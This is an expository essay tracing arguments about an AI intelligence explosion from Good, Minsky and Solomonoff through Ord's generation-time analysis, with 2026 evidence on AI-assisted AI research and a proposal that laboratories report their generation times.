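In 1962 Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In 1965 he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The two forecasts are compatible, because he could have thought 1978 the most likely date and still seen a large chance of a later one. Both were wrong, which is evidence that he misjudged how hard the first machine would be to build. His argument about what such a machine would do remains open, because nobody has yet tested it with a machine that meets his definition.

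### Minsky's self-improving programs

Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that is better than people at everything intellectual. In September 1966 Marvin Minsky described an explosion that could begin much earlier. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage. Minsky wrote that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not have both. He wrote that existing programs could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, but that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once people had written programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement".

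Like von Neumann's claim, this one is about a threshold, but for improvement instead of reproduction. A program could cross it while remaining far worse than people at most things, provided that it understood programs well enough. Minsky had no doubt that what followed would be fast and important. He wrote that the presence of intellectually superior beings would utterly change what people did and hoped for, whether or not people could keep some control.

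The argument is weakest where it infers rapid improvement from a capacity for self-improvement. A program may recognise only one kind of improvement and exhaust it. Recognising improvements is also hard, as Minsky had reason to know after years of work on the credit assignment problem. EURISKO, which could examine its own heuristics, later had trouble identifying which of its new ones were improvements.

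### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff regarded self-improvement as a critical point still to come. He noted that Newell and Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and that Lenat had not got EURISKO to devise good heuristics for itself. He placed this achievement third in a series of seven milestones:

| Milestone | What it is | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
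| A | The Dartmouth meeting | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including creative work | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more probably 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | Perhaps 5 or 10 years after B |
| E | Human-level problem solving in chosen fields, such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
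| F | A capacity near that of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | A capacity many times that of the community | About 11 years after F |

Solomonoff considered the general theory the main bottleneck, because too few people were working on it and companies were attracting the best students to more practical projects. If "a few years" means three, milestone G falls between about 2015 and 2069 according to the table, and more likely between 2016 and 2044.

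The step from E to F fills the gap in Good's definition. Solomonoff estimated that several thousand people were responsible for progress in computer science. Machines would contribute as much as these people only when there were about ten thousand copies of the first human-level machine. He thought making that many would take ten years, as computers became cheaper.

### Solomonoff's growth equations

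In 1985 the cost of a given amount of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff attributed this to the work of computer scientists. He reasoned that if machines doubled the number of computer scientists, the cost should halve in two years. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, who would lower the cost further.

His equations use three quantities. The size of the community, including machines, is c, with the human community counting as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much capacity as the whole human community has. Then

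dc/dt = Rx

and

d(ln x)/dt = ac.

The first equation means that the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. The second means that computing improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. A community of constant size 1 has to double x every four years, so a = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

Dividing the second equation by the first shows how x changes as the community grows: dx/dc = ac/R. Solving this and putting the result back into the first equation gives

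dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2.

When c is large, doubling the community makes it grow four times as fast. Solomonoff calculated that c reaches infinity after a finite time for any positive rate of spending:

| R | Solomonoff's time to infinity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years |

Exact integration gives slightly shorter times of 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting the spending to a hundredth makes the time to the end less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than the spending.

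Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold by 2025, to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which would put the "infinity point" around 2036.

The cost of computing has fallen much faster than he assumed. Genewein and colleagues put the improvement at about 1.5 times a year for six decades, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. Over forty years, that is a factor of about ten million, compared with a thousand under his assumption.

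In an afterword, Solomonoff wrote that he might have underestimated the cost of human-level hardware by a factor of 3 to 10. At the rate of improvement he assumed, this would push his calculated dates back by about 6 to 13 years. But he thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community by at least as much. He suggested that two experts in the same head would be better than two in the same room, because scientists working together have to communicate through speech and writing, while the parts of one large machine could exchange everything in detail.

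### What the infinity would require

Solomonoff did not believe that anything would become infinite, because an equation in science that gives an infinity, he wrote, usually stops being valid before that point. The critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. This had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only a faith, based on past performance, that more would be discovered. He still thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years, which would achieve milestone G.

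His equations show what this would involve. With R = 0.1 they give:

| Size of community, c | Years from the start | Time for the cost of computing to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 15 days |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 35 hours |

By the time the community has grown a hundredfold, it has to halve the cost of computing every fortnight. That leaves very little time to design a new kind of chip, equip a factory and install the machines. Such rapid halving is possible in the equations because they assume no delays. A discovery makes computing cheaper at once, and the money immediately buys more scientists. Tenfold growth is easier to believe, though halving the cost in five months would still be extraordinary.

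A hundredfold community would give people an enormous number of new technologies. Solomonoff listed advances of the previous hundred years, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, lasers and computers, and imagined all of them arriving in a single year. He hoped that the machines would explain each new technology and predict its social effects. If the machines could not explain a technology clearly, he wrote, people would be foolish to use it at all. The comparison assumes that a hundred times as many scientists make discoveries a hundred times as fast, even in subjects that depend on slow experiments.

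### When growth reaches infinity

Genewein and colleagues credit Solomonoff with the first discussion of this kind of growth in connection with AI that improves itself. A more general equation shows when it occurs. If A is a system's ability, many recent models assume that

dA/dt = kAʳ,

where k sets the overall speed and r describes how much ability helps in producing more ability. For large c, Solomonoff's equation is the case r = 2.

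To find how long the growth takes, divide both sides by Aʳ and integrate from the starting ability, A₀. If r is not 1,

A₀^(1−r) − A^(1−r) = (r − 1)kt.

When r is greater than 1, the term A^(1−r) shrinks to zero as A grows without limit. Setting it to zero gives the time at which A becomes infinite:

t* = A₀^(1−r) / ((r − 1)k).

This is a finite number. When r is less than 1, A^(1−r) itself grows without limit, so A takes forever to become infinite. When r is exactly 1 the growth is exponential, which also takes forever. For A₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 a year, four values of r give:

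| r | Ability after 10 years | Ability after 50 years | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12 | Never |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | Never |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 100 years |
| 2 | Infinite | – | 10 years |

After ten years, r = 1 and r = 1.1 give almost the same result, so an observer with imperfect measurements could hardly tell them apart, even though only one of them leads to infinity.

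The value of r depends on two effects that work against each other. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists include them. More efficient programs let the same computers run more artificial researchers, which speeds up research, though researchers who duplicate one another's work add less than their numbers suggest. At the same time, ideas become harder to find. If λ measures the benefit of extra researchers and β the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, then

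r = 1 + λ − β.

With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, and every doubling of efficiency raises the percentage rate of growth by about 15 per cent. If β is 0.9, r is 0.8, and every doubling lowers the rate by about 13 per cent. Whether gains shrink, which Good assumed they do not, therefore depends on whether λ or β is larger.

### Generation time

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, but work on designing each new machine cannot begin until the previous one exists. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time, a term already used for population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and he shows that accounting for it changes the conclusion.

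He illustrates this with a simplified version of Solomonoff's idea. Suppose researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are themselves programs that run on those computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many rounds fit into four years, and speed grows without limit before they are over. If every round takes two years, the same doublings never reach such a point:

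| Round | Length if each takes half as long as the last | Total time | Total time if each takes 2 years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 years | 6 years | 8 |
| 4 | 3 months | 3.75 years | 8 years | 16 |
| 10 | 34 hours | 3.996 years | 20 years | 1,024 |
| 21 | 1 minute | Just under 4 years | 42 years | 2,097,152 |

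If every round of improvement takes the same time, ability stays finite at any given date, however large each gain is. An ability that starts at 2 and is squared every two years exceeds four billion after ten years, but it is still finite because only five rounds have taken place. If the rounds shorten quickly, small gains are enough to pass every limit in a finite time. A machine that adds just 1 to its ability each round would do so within four years if its rounds took 2, 1, 0.5 years and so on.

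Ord proves that growth becomes infinite in finite time only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to more than any limit. Rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting the first condition. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on shrink towards zero, but the first million take 14 years and the total grows without limit. Rounds of 1, ¼, ⅑ years and so on meet the condition, since they all end within 20 months.

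This corrects a common inference from the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, in which any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite. Ord shows that even some continuous equations allow faster-than-exponential growth that never becomes infinite. If each of A researchers contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, ability can go from 2 to about 7, 168 and 1.1 million at equal intervals. He argues that such growth is the normal case once the rounds take time.

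Rounds cannot keep getting shorter forever, since nobody expects to make a chip or train a large model in one minute. Suppose the rounds in the example cannot take less than three months. They reach this minimum in the fourth round, when speed is 16 times the original. From then on, speed doubles every three months and so grows 16-fold a year, which is only exponential growth but still very fast. Ord therefore expects an explosion, if one occurs, to have several phases. Growth speeds up while machines take over the research and shorten the rounds, continues at a fast but steady percentage rate once the rounds can get no shorter, and slows as ability approaches some limit.

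The correction weakens Solomonoff's infinity point more than it weakens Good's argument. Good claimed only that machines would leave people far behind, and exponential growth could be enough for that. Ord himself warns that even a simple tenfold acceleration, which would fit a decade of progress into each year, could be dangerous.

### The evidence of 2026

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that sixty years of experience count against Good's argument. It reports that no system had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement by November 2025, and that every experiment designed to produce it made small gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. People had conceived all the major advances in AI model design. Annual research spending had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen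 from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

El Louadi is right that nobody had observed an intelligence explosion, but his other evidence is weaker. A test score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains must shrink as models approach it, regardless of how their ability changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved over 80 rounds, not one or two, although much of the system stayed fixed. Most of the sixty years since Good made his claim provide little evidence about it, because no machine could do AI research during that time.

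That is no longer true of parts of the work. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. The figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index and are not an independent assessment, since the company used its own models to make the ratings.

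The rise is steep, but the index measures Claude's share of the work, not the speed of research. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly, and people did the rest one task after another at their old pace, the work would take 74 per cent as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude may also speed up work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check its work. The index does not separate these effects or measure whether each model makes the next one arrive sooner.

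Conitzer judges that AI already speeds up AI research while people still do some of the steps, but finds less direct evidence that a system could create a significantly better successor on its own. In a small experiment, he asked an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It carried out the whole process from a single request with almost no detail. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far less capable than the one that made it, largely, he thinks, because he had little computing power. The experiment shows that a machine can now perform many of the steps in Good's argument, but it does not test the step on which the explosion depends, in which a machine builds one better than itself.

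Genewein and colleagues likewise write that the automation of AI research has only just begun. They estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5, investment grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3. Together these increase the effective computing power available for AI about tenfold a year. This growth is extremely fast, but it is not by itself evidence of a feedback loop, since people produced most of it and investors paid for a large part. Self-improvement could raise the rate further. Genewein and colleagues add that in finite systems obstacles usually slow such growth into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows at what point this will happen with AI.

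Some of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Conitzer quotes Anthropic's post *When AI Builds Itself*, which argues that even with more intelligence, learning what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades. A machine might therefore improve quickly at designing machines while medicine advanced much more slowly than Good expected in 1962.

Ability is also hard to measure. Ord points out that the length of task an AI system can complete reliably could become infinite without the system becoming infinitely intelligent. The system would only have stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind, and it might still learn slowly or lack originality. A limited run of figures also cannot show whether ability will become infinite. If ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, many people would conclude that it would become infinite.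 But if the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, ability would grow faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date.

Ord therefore suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These times are more directly relevant to Solomonoff's model than the share of work that machines do. If each new model takes six months however capable the last one was, there can be no infinity point. If the interval fell from six months to three and then to six weeks, growth would probably be speeding up, though the laboratories would still have to find out how much shorter it could get.
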